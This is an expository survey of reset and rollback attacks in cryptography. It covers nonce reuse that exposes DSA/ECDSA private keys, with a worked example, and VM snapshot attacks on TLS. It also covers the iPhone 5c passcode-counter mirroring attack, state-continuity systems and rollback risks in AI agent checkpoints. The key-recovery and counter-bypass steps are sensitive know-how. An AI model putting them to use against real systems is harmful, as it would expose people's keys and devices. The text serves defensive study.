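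The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, both need a nonce, a random number that the signer keeps secret and uses for only one signature. DSA has the same public parameters, p, q and g, as Schnorr's protocol. The private key is a number x, and the public key is gˣ mod p. To sign a message whose hash is H, the signer draws a nonce k and computes

r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q
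s = (H + x·r) / k mod q.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Suppose the signer uses the same k for two messages with hashes H₁ and H₂. Both signatures then have the same r, and subtracting one equation for s from the other removes the private key:

s₁ − s₂ = (H₁ − H₂) / k mod q.

An attacker knows everything in this equation except k, so it can compute the nonce and then the key:

k = (H₁ − H₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod q
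x = (s₁·k − H₁) / r mod q.

For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, x = 7 and k = 4. Since 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11, r is 5. A message with hash 3 gets the signature (5, 4), and one with hash 8 gets (5, 8). The attacker computes k = (3 − 8)/(4 − 8) = 5/4. Modulo 11, dividing by 4 means multiplying by 3, so k is 5 × 3 = 15, which leaves remainder 4. The key is then (4 × 4 − 3)/5 = 13/5. Dividing by 5 means multiplying by 9, and 13 × 9 = 117 leaves remainder 7, the value of x.

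ECDSA takes r from a point on an elliptic curve but computes s in the same way, so the same two formulas break it. The attacker needs only the signatures, which are often public, and can find the ones to combine by looking for a repeated r. Two signatures on the same message with the same nonce are identical, so they don't help.

### Restoring browsers and web servers

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this attack works on ordinary web servers. They studied virtual machines, which are simulated computers run on a physical one by a program called a hypervisor. A full snapshot saves a virtual machine's memory as well as its disk, including the state of the random number generators and any random numbers that programs have drawn but not yet used. Their experiments used TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

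Security experts at the time recommended browsing inside a virtual machine and returning to a clean snapshot after an infection. In the most common form of TLS, the browser picked a random secret and encrypted it with the website's public key, and both sides derived their session keys from that secret. If a restored browser sent the same secret to two websites, either site could decrypt the browser's traffic with the other.

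Ristenpart and Yilek loaded each browser, took a snapshot of the machine and restored it twice, visiting a different test server each time. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. It added new randomness only once every 100 mouse events, so it sent different secrets only if the user caused that many after the restore, for example by moving the mouse 100 pixels. Chrome on Linux repeated its secret if it had visited an encrypted page before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to both servers, but they sometimes sent the same secret twice to one server.

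The server experiment used Apache, then the most widely used web server for encrypted pages, with a DSA key. In this form of TLS, the server signs a message that includes a random value from the client, so an attacker who connects twice gets signatures on two different messages. Before each connection, Apache added the time in seconds, a process number and part of the program's working memory to its random number generator. After a restore, the process number and memory contents were usually the same as before, so the attacker only had to connect at the same second on the server's clock. One person managed this by watching the clock and pressing a key.

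For a remote attack, Ristenpart and Yilek wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second after the restore. They ran five trials in each configuration and compared all ten pairs of trials.

| Hypervisor | Clock synchronised | Physical machine restarted before each trial | Pairs with the same session ID | Pairs with the same DSA nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
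| VMware | No | Yes | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A single pair of signatures with the same nonce is enough to compute the key, so five of the six configurations exposed it. Synchronising the clock should have prevented the attack, but the restored machines often answered connections before they corrected their clocks. The fifth row is the only one in which VMware consistently corrected the clock first.

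### Signalling a restore

Cloud providers in 2010 generally saved only the disk and restarted the operating system, and these attacks did not seem to work after a restart. Full snapshots have since become a routine way to start machines quickly. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes a service that initialises a customer's application once, saves its memory and disk, and starts every new virtual machine from that copy. The machines therefore share any secret or random seed that the application created during initialisation. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, explains that software random number generators in such clones produce the same stream of numbers unless reseeded, while a generator built into the processor does not have this problem.

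Hypervisors can now signal a restore. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random number that the hypervisor places in the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor changes the number when it restores a snapshot or backup or clones the machine, but not when it pauses the machine or moves it to another host while running. Linux has used this number to reseed its kernel's random number generator since version 5.18, released in 2022.

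Donenfeld (2022), who developed the Linux driver, explains in *propagating vmgenid outward and upward* that the notification may arrive after the machine has resumed, and that the delay is longer on Windows. A program that requests a nonce in that interval may get a repeated one. Donenfeld would have preferred a counter that the kernel could check every time it used the generator, which would eliminate this interval, but Microsoft had written the specification and several hypervisors had already implemented it. In reply, Laszlo Ersek asked whether the kernel could check the 128-bit number in the same way. That would work only if the hypervisor always changed the number before resuming the machine.

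Reseeding the kernel also does not protect programs that keep their own random number generators. Chalios and Graf (2022), in *#snapsafe*, point out that these generators and supposedly unique identifiers remain identical in every clone. Linux 6.8 began to notify programs of a restore, but its developers withdrew the feature, and Chalios (2024), in *vmgenid*, proposed it again for services such as network managers. Itazuri (2026), in *ptp*, proposes Linux patches that add a restore counter and a notification that programs can wait for. Firecracker, AWS's hypervisor for small virtual machines, supports these features. Linux also offers programs a fast random function that checks whether the kernel has reseeded. Other systems may lack even the basic protection. A bug report for the operating system NetBSD describes two standard random functions that do not reseed after cloning.

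For now, application developers must do much of the work. AWS advises them to create secrets and identifiers only after a machine has started, to use libraries that get their randomness from the kernel, and to replace the standard OpenSSL cryptographic library with a version that AWS has patched for snapshots. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* also recommends deleting the file in which Linux may save a random seed for the next start.

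Even if every generator reseeds immediately, a program may still hold in memory a nonce it drew before the snapshot, so it has to discard such values after a restore. The signals also come from the hypervisor, so they are useless against an attacker who controls it. Cryptographic operations that can tolerate a repeated random number are therefore safer.

### Deriving the nonce from the key and the message

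A signer can compute its nonce from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. RFC 6979, Thomas Pornin's 2013 specification, does this for DSA and ECDSA using HMAC, a keyed hash function that serves as a pseudorandom function. EdDSA, a Schnorr-like signature scheme, derives the nonce by hashing part of its secret key with the message. The message works like the determining message in the repaired proofs, because once it is fixed, so is everything else that goes into an honest signature.

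After a reset, the signer gives a repeated message the same signature, so an observer learns only that it signed that message twice, which the observer already knows if the messages are public. If the messages are secret and the observer sees only the signatures, a repeated signature reveals that two messages were the same, with or without a reset.

An attacker who can disturb the signer's hardware can break this method by making the signer compute two different challenges for the same message. The attacker first gets a correct Schnorr signature, then requests the same one again and uses a voltage glitch to corrupt the hash. The nonce stays the same but the challenge changes, so the attacker can use the formula for Schnorr's protocol to compute the private key. The attacker has to know the faulty challenge, but if the glitch flips only one bit, the attacker can try each possibility and check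 the resulting key against the public key.

For this attacker, every repeated request to a deterministic signer is like a same-coins reset. Repetition also helps an attacker who measures the device's power consumption, because averaging many measurements of the same calculation removes noise. Fresh randomness makes both attacks harder.

### Hedged nonces

A hedged signer computes its nonce from the private key, the message and a fresh random number, so it does not rely on any one of them alone. Ristenpart and Yilek apply this method to cryptographic operations in general. An operation that would have used the random string R uses this instead:

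Hedge(R, name of the operation, all its inputs).

The function Hedge is HMAC with R as its key, repeated with a counter until it has produced enough bits. For a signature, the inputs are the private key and the message. The output is suitable as a nonce in three situations:

- R is fresh.
- R repeats but stays secret, and the inputs differ each time.
- The attacker knows or even chooses R, but some input, such as the private key, is secret and unpredictable.

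The second situation covers a server that is restored from a snapshot and then signs a different message. In the third, Ristenpart and Yilek prove that an attacker who chooses R for every signature is at most twice as likely to forge one as an attacker against the original scheme with good randomness. The proof treats HMAC as an ideal random function. Signatures keep the same format, so existing verification software still works.

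Hedging adds little overhead. In OpenSSL, it increased the median time for a DSA signature by 8% with a 1,024-bit key, from 1,324 to 1,426 microseconds, and by 3% with a 2,048-bit key. RSA encryption with a 1,024-bit key took up to 32% longer, but was already fast. The time to open a TLS connection did not change noticeably. The modification added 773 lines of code.

If a reset makes the signer sign the same message with the same R, it produces the same signature, which still reveals that the messages were equal. Repeating R also removes hedging's protection against faults. An attacker who can restore the signer with the same R and then disturb its hardware gets two challenges for one nonce, just as with a deterministic signer. Hedging also does not help much when a machine generates a new long-term key, because R is usually the only input, so two clones with the same R create the same key.

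### What US standards prescribe

FIPS 186-5, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, now allows DSA only for checking old signatures. It permits ECDSA with random nonces, ECDSA with the deterministic nonces of RFC 6979, and EdDSA, which is deterministic. It does not define a hedged version of ECDSA or EdDSA.

FIPS 204, from 2024, makes hedging the default for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA signature contains an answer of the form z = y + c·s, where s is part of the private key, c is a challenge computed from the message, and y is a random mask. As in Schnorr's protocol, two answers with the same mask and different challenges would expose s. The default version derives the mask from a secret in the private key, the message and a fresh 256-bit random number. NIST also permits a deterministic version, which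 replaces the random number with zeros, but advises against it on devices where an attacker could measure or disturb the computation and no other defence is available. The same software can verify signatures from both versions.

Designers who can choose should therefore normally use a hedged nonce, because it adds protection against faults and is still safe after a restore. Deterministic nonces suit a device that has no reliable source of randomness and that attackers cannot physically reach.

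### Encryption when a nonce repeats

Reusing a nonce can be just as harmful in encryption, where the nonce is usually public. Many ciphers, including the widely used AES-GCM, turn the key and the nonce into a string of random-looking bits and add these to the message bit by bit, so that a message bit flips wherever the string has a 1. Suppose two messages are encrypted with the same string, 0011. Then 1100 becomes 1111, and 1010 becomes 1001. Adding the two encrypted messages gives 0110, which is also the sum of the originals, because the string cancels out. An attacker who knows that the first message was 1100 can then compute the second. An attacker who can reset the machine can make it encrypt a chosen message with the old nonce and use the result to decrypt the earlier message. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge messages.

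In 2006, Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton proposed encryption that tolerates repeated nonces. Their method computes a short tag from the key and the whole message, then uses this tag to encrypt the message. AES-GCM-SIV works similarly and also includes a nonce in the calculation. If the nonce repeats, different messages still get unrelated encryptions, and an observer learns only whether two messages were equal. The machine must read the whole message before it can output the first encrypted bit, so the method is less suitable for long streams.

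Knowing whether two encrypted messages are equal can help an attacker when there are few possible messages. If a server encrypts a four-digit PIN and an attacker can make it encrypt other values with the same nonce, the attacker can find the PIN with at most 10,000 resets. The method therefore works best with a limit on how often an outsider can restore the machine.

Ristenpart and Yilek achieve the same protection by hedging an existing cipher with R, the key and the message. Public-key encryption is harder to protect because the sender has no secret key to include. If R repeats but stays secret, the ciphertexts again reveal only whether two messages are equal. But an attacker who learns R can encrypt every plausible message and compare the results, so only unpredictable messages remain safe. Hedging also fixes the browsers' problem in the experiment above. It makes the random secret depend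 on the server's certificate, so a restored browser sends different secrets to different servers.

### Non-interactive proofs after a partial reset

A prover that uses the Fiat–Shamir method produces exactly the same non-interactive proof when it repeats a statement with the same random tape, so this kind of reset reveals nothing new. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that widely used proof systems fail when an attacker can reset only part of the prover's randomness.

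Their definition, strong resettable non-interactive zero-knowledge, lets an attacker choose which parts of the tape the prover reuses and which it draws afresh, instead of resetting the whole tape. They give two reasons for the stronger definition: an attacker can induce faults in secure hardware, and a virtual machine's state may be only partly restored. A restored Linux machine can behave like this if its kernel has reseeded but a program still uses random numbers from its own memory.

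The attacks recover the witness from three kinds of systems. The simplest are Fiat–Shamir versions of three-message protocols such as Schnorr's. These often include context in the hash, such as a message or a session number. If the prover reuses k after the context has changed, it answers a different challenge with the same k, and the formula for Schnorr's protocol gives the secret.

Adding a random salt to the hash can also let an attacker extract the secret from a rewound prover. Abdolmaleki and colleagues broke this method for a broad class of protocols. Suppose a prover runs 128 copies of the square-root proof in parallel and hashes their first messages with a salt to get 128 challenge bits. An attacker rewinds the prover so that it reuses all the random numbers behind its first messages but draws a new salt. The new salt changes about half of the challenge bits, as a second challenge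 from a verifier would. Any changed bit gives the attacker both answers for the same first message, which together reveal the square root.

The third kind consists of succinct proof systems that draw their masks independently of one another. Succinct proof systems produce very short proofs of long computations, and a mask is a random value that hides part of the witness. PLONK and Bulletproofs are two well-known systems of this kind. PLONK encodes secret values as a polynomial, adds a mask to it, and later reveals the masked polynomial's value at a challenge point. For example, f(X) = 7 + 4X modulo 11 hides the secret 7 with the mask 4. The value f(3) = 8 alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has some mask that gives the same value. But if the prover reuses the mask and also reveals f(5) = 5, the two values determine the line and therefore the secret, f(0)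 = 7.

In PLONK itself, the challenge point also depends on random numbers that the prover uses after it has masked the witness. An attacker can keep the mask and refresh those later numbers, so that each proof reveals the same polynomial's value at a new point. A polynomial that hides n secret values has n + 2 coefficients, including two for the mask, so its values at n + 2 different points are enough to reconstruct it. For a computation with a million steps, the attacker needs about a million proofs, or fewer if they already know some of the secret values. In Bulletproofs, each proof with reused masks gives the attacker another linear equation for the secret values, and enough equations determine them.

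Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose a compiler that protects any non-interactive zero-knowledge proof by changing only how the prover generates its randomness. As in the repaired interactive proofs, a pseudorandom function supplies the random choices. Proofs stay the same size and verifiers need no new software, but the prover does slightly more work.

An ordinary pseudorandom function is not enough, because its key comes from the tape and an attacker may be able to reset part of the key. Suppose the function computes the first half of its output from the first half of its key, and the second half from the second. Its outputs look random as long as the whole key is secret. But if an attacker keeps the first half of the key and refreshes the second, the prover repeats some of its masks and changes the rest, which is what the attacks need. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore require a pseudorandom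 function that remains secure under partial key resets, so that refreshing any part of the key changes the entire output unpredictably.

The prover has to generate all its randomness this way. If a program derives its masks from the function but takes its salt directly from the operating system, a restore could repeat the masks with a different salt. Even a prover that derives everything from the function produces the same proof if the whole tape and all the inputs repeat, so anyone who sees both copies can tell that it ran twice from the same state.

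## What repeated queries reveal, and how to limit them

If a party has to answer questions about a secret, an adversary who can reset that party can ask as many questions as it likes. Suppose the lowest price a seller's negotiating program will accept, its reservation price, is a secret whole number from 0 to 1023. The program answers each offer with yes or no, and flawless cryptography hides everything else. A buyer who can reset the program needs only ten offers to find the price.

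If the price is 700, offers of 511, 767, 639 and 703 get the answers no, yes, no and yes, which leaves the prices from 640 to 703. Each further offer halves the range, and after 671, 687, 695, 699, 701 and 700, only 700 remains. The buyer resets the program after every offer, including the last, so the program has no record of the offers or its answers, and the buyer can open the real negotiation with 700. Better cryptography would not help, because the program gave only the answers it was supposed to.

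### The resettable ideal model

In secure computation, two parties with private inputs x₁ and x₂ compute a function f(x₁, x₂) together, and neither should learn more than the result. Cryptographers define this by comparison with an ideal world, in which both parties hand their inputs to a trusted party that computes f for them. Goyal and Sahai, in *Resettably Secure Computation* (2009), extended this ideal world to a user who can reset the other party, a smart card. It works as follows:

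1. The user chooses one of the card's combinations of input and random tape.
2. The card sends its input x₁ to the trusted party, and the user sends x₂.
3. The trusted party computes f(x₁, x₂), tossing coins if f requires them.
4. If one of the parties is dishonest, it receives the result first and decides whether the other party gets the result or an error message.
5. A dishonest user may call for a reset at any point. The procedure then starts again, and the user may choose a different x₂.

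A protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary that attacks the real protocol, an efficient adversary in the ideal world can produce an outcome that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. A user who resets the real card therefore learns nothing that they could not learn by asking the trusted party for f(x₁, x₂) with various values of x₂.

A useful definition has to include this last step because a user can follow the real protocol honestly with one input, reset the card, and follow it again with another, obtaining two correct values of f. If the adversary could ask the trusted party only once, it would have to guess the second value, and almost every protocol would count as insecure, however well it was designed.

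With this concession, Goyal and Sahai proved that a secure protocol exists for every efficiently computable function, provided that only one party, chosen in advance, can be reset. Their method starts with a protocol that is secure when both parties follow the instructions. As in the repaired zero-knowledge proofs, the card derives its coins from a determining message, here the user's commitment to its own input and coins. The user then proves, with resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments, that each later message agrees with the commitment. To try a new input, the user must start again with a new commitment.

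Yehuda Lindell had proved that, for a large class of functions, no protocol without trusted setup stays secure when many sessions run at once and the ideal world allows only one query per session. Goyal and Sahai's protocols do cover these functions, because their ideal world allows more queries. Resettable security in this more general sense therefore does not imply concurrent security, although it does for zero-knowledge.

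The theorem also does not guarantee that three runs of the protocol reveal only three values of f. In the proof, the ideal adversary may need more resets than the real one, although the two numbers are polynomially related. Goyal and Sahai left open whether a protocol could bring the two numbers closer together. A designer who can limit an attacker to three runs therefore needs a separate argument about how much those runs reveal.

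### Functions that can withstand repeated queries

When there are few queries, counting the possible answers gives a limit on what they reveal. If each answer has b bits and the adversary gets q of them, it sees at most 2^(bq) different sequences of answers. For a secret drawn uniformly from N possibilities, and a function without randomness, its chance of naming the secret is therefore at most

2^(bq) / N.

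After three yes-or-no answers, the buyer has at most an 8/1,024 chance (less than 1%) of naming the exact reservation price, but the answers can still narrow the range to 128 prices. After ten answers, this upper bound reaches 1.

Goyal and Sahai use the comparison of two fortunes as an example of a function that becomes useless under resets. In this classic problem, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much they have. If one can reset the other, thirty comparisons are enough to find any fortune below a billion dollars to the dollar.

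Their example of a function that remains useful is signing messages without seeing them, but only if the messages have a certain property. Suppose a company's device signs purchase orders of up to $1,000 this way. An employee who resets it repeatedly still gets signatures only on orders within the limit. The signatures contain enough information to determine the signing key, but computing the key from them is infeasible. With an ordinary protocol for secure computation, resets might reveal the whole key. The device still cannot limit how many orders it signs, so a company that wants to limit total spending needs another control.

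Anyone who designs a resettable party should therefore ask what its function reveals to someone who can evaluate it on every input. Changing the function may reduce what it reveals. For example, a seller who rounds the reservation price up to a multiple of 64 reveals only the rounded price, but will refuse some acceptable offers. Goyal and Sahai suggest that techniques from privacy-preserving data analysis could yield other suitable functions. These techniques often add random noise to answers, which protects the data only if the number of queries is limited, because an adversary can average many noisy answers.

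Sometimes an adversary can repeat a query without resetting anyone. Suppose the seller sends a single message from which the buyer can compute the program's answer to one offer, and then goes offline. The buyer can keep the message and run the computation again with a different offer. Ananth, Bhardwaj and Gupte (2026), in *Non Interactive MPC, (Quantumly) Revisited*, describe this as an inherent barrier for classical protocols of this kind. The adversary learns the entire residual function, which is f with the honest party's input fixed.

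### When every party can be reset

Goyal and Sahai also gave a protocol for several parties that stays secure when the adversary can reset all of them, as long as a majority is honest. Their two-party protocol is secure only if the adversary cannot reset one particular party. Goyal and Maji, in *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* (2011), removed both restrictions for most functions, so the adversary may control any number of parties and reset all the others. They built on the simultaneously resettable zero-knowledge protocol of Deng, Goyal and Sahai.

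In the conference version of their paper, Goyal and Maji claimed that the method works for all efficiently computable functions. In a corrected version, they withdraw this claim and exclude functions that behave like pseudorandom functions for at least some inputs. They require that an efficient algorithm can compress any number of the answers an adversary has collected into a short string. Another algorithm must be able to reproduce each answer from this string, the query and the earlier answers. The string's length may depend on the size of the honest parties' inputs but not on the number of queries.

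The negotiating program meets this condition. The highest offer it refused and the lowest offer it accepted take up twenty bits and determine its answers to all the adversary's offers. A device that returns the values of a pseudorandom function does not meet it, because a million of its outputs look like a million independent random strings. The condition matters because the simulator, like Barak's, commits to a program that must predict another party's message from a short input. That message may depend on every answer the adversary has seen, so the answers have to fit into the short input.

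The exclusion also seems to cover the signing device, at least if it signs deterministically. In a secure signature scheme, nobody can predict the signature on a new message from earlier ones, so there is no obvious way to compress the signatures. If the exclusion does apply, then signing, one of the most useful functions for a resettable device, has a general protocol when only the device can be reset, but not when the other party can be reset too.

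Any resettably secure protocol can run on devices that don't store session state between messages. After each message, the device encrypts its current state, adds an authentication code and sends the result to the other party, which returns it with the next message. A dishonest party can return an older state, but this is equivalent to a reset, which the protocol withstands.

### A counter that an attacker rewound

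If repeated answers reveal too much, the party has to limit how many it gives, which requires some state that the adversary cannot rewind. For example, a negotiating program could count the offers it has received and stop after three, but the limit has no effect if a reset also rewinds the count.

Apple's iPhone 5c had this weakness. The phone combined the user's passcode with a secret key built into its processor, so an attacker had to try every guess on the phone itself. After several wrong guesses the phone imposed delays of up to an hour, and the owner could set it to erase all data after ten. But it stored the count of failed attempts in a separate memory chip. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that an attacker could copy the chip's contents, enter six wrong passcodes, restore the copy and enter six more.

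Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. The equipment cost less than $100. Skorobogatov also made a working duplicate of the chip. By preparing several duplicates in advance and swapping them, an attacker could finish in about 20 hours, or about three months for a six-digit passcode. The director of the FBI had said a few months earlier that this method "doesn't work".

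The attack did not break any encryption. Skorobogatov recommends longer passcodes and stronger authentication between the processor and the memory chip. But the authentication has to verify that the data are current as well as genuine, because an old copy contains exactly what the phone once wrote.

### State continuity

A system has state continuity if it always resumes in the state it was in before an interruption. To prevent a return to an older state, a program can increase a trusted counter at every step, include the counter's value in the saved state, and reject any saved state with an older value. But *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) points out that if the machine crashes after the program increases the counter but before it saves the new state, every saved state is out of date and the program can never run again. If the program instead accepts the previous state after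 a crash, an attacker can cause a crash and then send a different request.

Memoir solves this by allowing a retry only with the same request. A small protected memory holds a summary of all the requests so far:

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where rₙ is the nth request. Before the program runs, ordinary software saves the previous state and the new request on disk. After a crash, it gives both back to the program, which computes the hash and continues only if the result matches the protected summary. The program takes its random numbers from a generator whose seed is part of the saved state, so it repeats its earlier answer exactly. A buyer who cuts the power after offering 511 can get the answer to 511 again, but cannot offer 767 from the same state.

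Memoir updates the summary before the program handles the request. Otherwise, an attacker might enter a password, infer from a slow response that it was wrong, and cut the power before the attempt was counted. Parno and colleagues used Memoir for a password checker with limited attempts and for a database that limits how much information its noisy answers may reveal in total. They gave a computer-checked proof that the design is correct, but assumed that an attacker cannot read the machine's memory or examine its processor with special equipment.

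The protected memory in the hardware used for Memoir was designed for only about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the machine starts. It keeps the latest part of the summary in a register that loses its contents when the power goes off, and copies that part to permanent memory before shutdown, so it needs a backup power supply. If an attacker disconnects the backup supply, the program detects the missing update and refuses to continue.

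### Storing the latest state on several machines

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the operating system. Such a program usually stores its data encrypted on an ordinary disk, so the operating system cannot read the data but can return an old copy. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account with a balance of 300. The owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, restores the state with the balance of 300, and sends 100 to a third person. An attacker can also start two copies of the program and send updates to one and queries to the other.

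Intel's SGX, the environment studied in ROTE, had its own counters, but anyone could delete them all by reinstalling the supporting software or removing the battery on the main circuit board. ROTE instead stores each program's counter on a group of machines. When the program restarts, it retrieves the latest value from the other machines and compares it with the one in its saved state.

The group must have enough machines that some honest one always remembers the latest update. If f machines may be under the attacker's control and u may be unreachable, ROTE needs

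n = f + 2u + 1

machines. Each update and each later query can then reach n − u = f + u + 1 of them. Any two sets of this size have at least f + 1 machines in common, so at least one machine in both is honest. With f = 1 and u = 1, for example, the group needs four machines and has to reach three. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can violate the integrity of the data only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

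A program has to call ROTE's functions to get this protection. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) protects unmodified programs by running below the file system and copying everything they write to disk to other machines. It waits for a remote copy only when the program or file system needs data stored permanently before continuing, and copies everything else in the background. After an attack, it restores the disk to a state that could have followed an ordinary crash. Many earlier systems only detect a rollback, so they stop the program from using old data but may leave it unable to continue.

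ROLLBACCINE cannot protect data that a program has not yet written to disk. Suppose a password checker increases its count of failed attempts but answers before forcing the new count to disk. An attacker can read the answer and crash the machine while the new count is still only in memory. The old count is then the latest one on disk, so ROLLBACCINE has no rollback to detect. The program therefore has to write each attempt to disk before it answers.

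The following table shows the measured costs.

| System | Added cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir | 76 ms per request | Of this, 43 ms to write the request to disk and 33 ms to update the protected memory |
| Memoir, second version | 17 ms less | Needs backup power |
| SGX counter | 80–250 ms per increase | Unusable after about 1.05 million writes |
| ROTE | 1–2 ms per update | All machines on one local network |
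| ROLLBACCINE | At most 19% in speed and delay | Database, distributed file system and web server tests |
| ROLLBACCINE, mail server test | 71% in speed, with 2.7 times the delay | Program often forces data onto the disk |

When the machines in a ROTE group were in different parts of the world, an update took hundreds of milliseconds or longer, so fast updates depend on keeping the machines close together. But if they are all in one data centre, one operator may control them all and be able to reset them together.

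*Chimera* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments still do not guarantee state continuity. In *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for protected virtual machines, a trusted party outside the host keeps the counters, and each counter update needs a message to that party and a reply. Grouping several writes into one update saves time, but an attacker can then undo all the writes since the last update without detection. The trusted party must also check which virtual machine may resume from the stored state, or an attacker could start a second copy.

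Blocking every rollback would stop operators from restoring an old state when they need to, for example after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents REBOUND, a framework that permits authorised rollbacks, makes them auditable and blocks all others.

### One-time programs

A one-time program would limit queries without a counter or a remote record. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. The recipient can run the program only once, on an input of its choice. Ordinary software can't enforce this limit, because the recipient can copy the program before running it.

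Special hardware can limit the buyer to one offer. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC_0 Adversaries* (2025) describes the basic component, a one-time memory, which stores two strings and lets the recipient read only one. For offers between 0 and 1023, the seller could send an encrypted program with ten such memories, one for each bit of the offer. Each memory holds one key for the bit 0 and another for the bit 1. The program needs one key from every memory to run, so the buyer has to choose a single offer. However, each memory must permanently destroy the other key when the buyer reads one. If the buyer can restore the memory's contents, as Skorobogatov did with the phone's memory chip, they can make a second offer.

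Quantum states cannot replace such hardware for deterministic functions, as Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it may change it, so a seller could try to encode the program in a state that the buyer disturbs by reading the answer. But if the answer to a given input is certain, reading it hardly changes the state, and the buyer can run the computation backwards to recover the program. The negotiating program always gives the same answer to the same offer, so the buyer could still ask all ten questions.

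Two groups published constructions for randomised functions in 2025. If the program returns one of a huge number of possible outputs at random, keeping that output can prevent the recipient from recovering the program. For example, a program that produces randomised signatures can be limited to signing one message. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that randomness alone is not enough, because the recipient can extract whatever all the possible outputs for an input have in common, and can do this for many inputs. Attaching a random number to the seller's answer therefore does not hide the price, because every possible output for a given offer still includes the same yes or no.

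Gupte and colleagues also proved that no general method can turn every function, or even every randomised classical function, into the most secure one-time program possible, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem that has a statistical zero-knowledge proof. For a narrower class of programs, whose users can test whether the quantum state is still intact, they found a method that works for all functions. It relies on the classical oracle model, in which everyone can run certain programs but nobody can look inside them. Real software would need very strong obfuscation to approximate this.

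*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for programs that remember earlier queries and answer only a fixed number of them. One example is restricted access to a powerful AI model. The customer would run the program on its own quantum computer, and the program would enforce the limit. Each step uses up a quantum token that works with only one input, so the customer cannot return to an earlier step and continue differently. The size of the program grows only slowly with the number of permitted queries. This construction also needs the classical oracle model, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to define and build such programs without it.

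Ananth and colleagues use quantum states to limit what the recipient can learn in protocols where one party sends a single message and leaves. One of their two-party protocols does not use the oracle model and assumes only that the learning with errors problem is hard. It covers certain randomised functions whose outputs look random, and is secure only if both parties follow the protocol.

*Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) instead constructs one-time programs that are secure against adversaries who can perform only a limited number of quantum operations in succession. The recipient can store such a program for later use, whereas many earlier schemes are secure only if the adversary must measure the state within a short time or has little quantum memory. The new programs would no longer be secure if an adversary could run longer quantum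 computations than the designer assumed.

### Limiting the damage when the counter fails

Since any counter may fail, Goyal and Sahai suggest combining a counter with a resettably secure protocol. The device counts its runs and applies a pseudorandom function to the current count to get the random coins for each run. As long as the counter rises, every run has new coins and the protocol gives the ordinary guarantee for secure computation. If an attacker rewinds the counter, the device reuses old coins, but the attacker gains only the ability to run the protocol several times with inputs of its choice.

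A negotiating program with this protection could count offers and stop after answering three. A buyer who can rewind the counter can still get ten answers, enough to reveal the reservation price, but cannot extract a signing key or any other secret that the answers do not reveal. Goyal and Sahai say both of their protocols are easy to change this way, but they do not know whether the change works for every resettably secure protocol.

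## Checking an AI agent for rollback failures

Programs that run AI agents save checkpoints so that an agent can continue after a crash and a user can undo its mistakes. Restoring a checkpoint is a reset, so the questions from the first section apply to it. Take an agent that pays a company's invoices. It reads an invoice, gets a manager's approval, tells the bank to transfer the money, and files the receipt. Its reset specification might look like this:

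| Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What is secret? | The bank login, the approval token and any confidential text in the conversation |
| What holds state? | The conversation, the list of finished steps, files, running programs and the bank's records |
| Where does the randomness come from? | The model's sampling, random number generators in its tools, and replies from outside services |
| Who can restore a session? | The user, an administrator, the framework after a crash, and anyone who can cause a crash |
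| What stays as it is? | The bank's records, sent emails, and any files or programs that the checkpoint leaves out |

An attacker can trigger a restore without access to the checkpoints. Many frameworks restore an agent automatically after a crash, so an outside service can cause a reset by sending a reply that makes the agent fail. An employee with access to the rewind function can also use it deliberately. On the app-building platform Replit, team administrators can roll back work across users' sessions, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

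Some agents can reset themselves. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note. On 82 engineering tasks, agents succeeded more often this way than by continuing or starting over. Unlike a reset party in the cryptographic model, such an agent keeps some memory of the abandoned attempt.

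### What three kinds of checkpoint restore

The recovery boundary is the part of a system's state that a checkpoint restores. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three common boundaries: the framework's own records, the agent's working files, and the whole machine.

LangGraph, a library for building agents out of separate steps, saves checkpoints that contain the conversation, intermediate results and the steps still to come, but not the files the agent has changed. Restoring a checkpoint reruns only the steps after it. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that these steps include model calls and requests to outside services, which may return different results. The agent also repeats any request for human approval that it made after the checkpoint, but approvals given earlier are part of the restored state.

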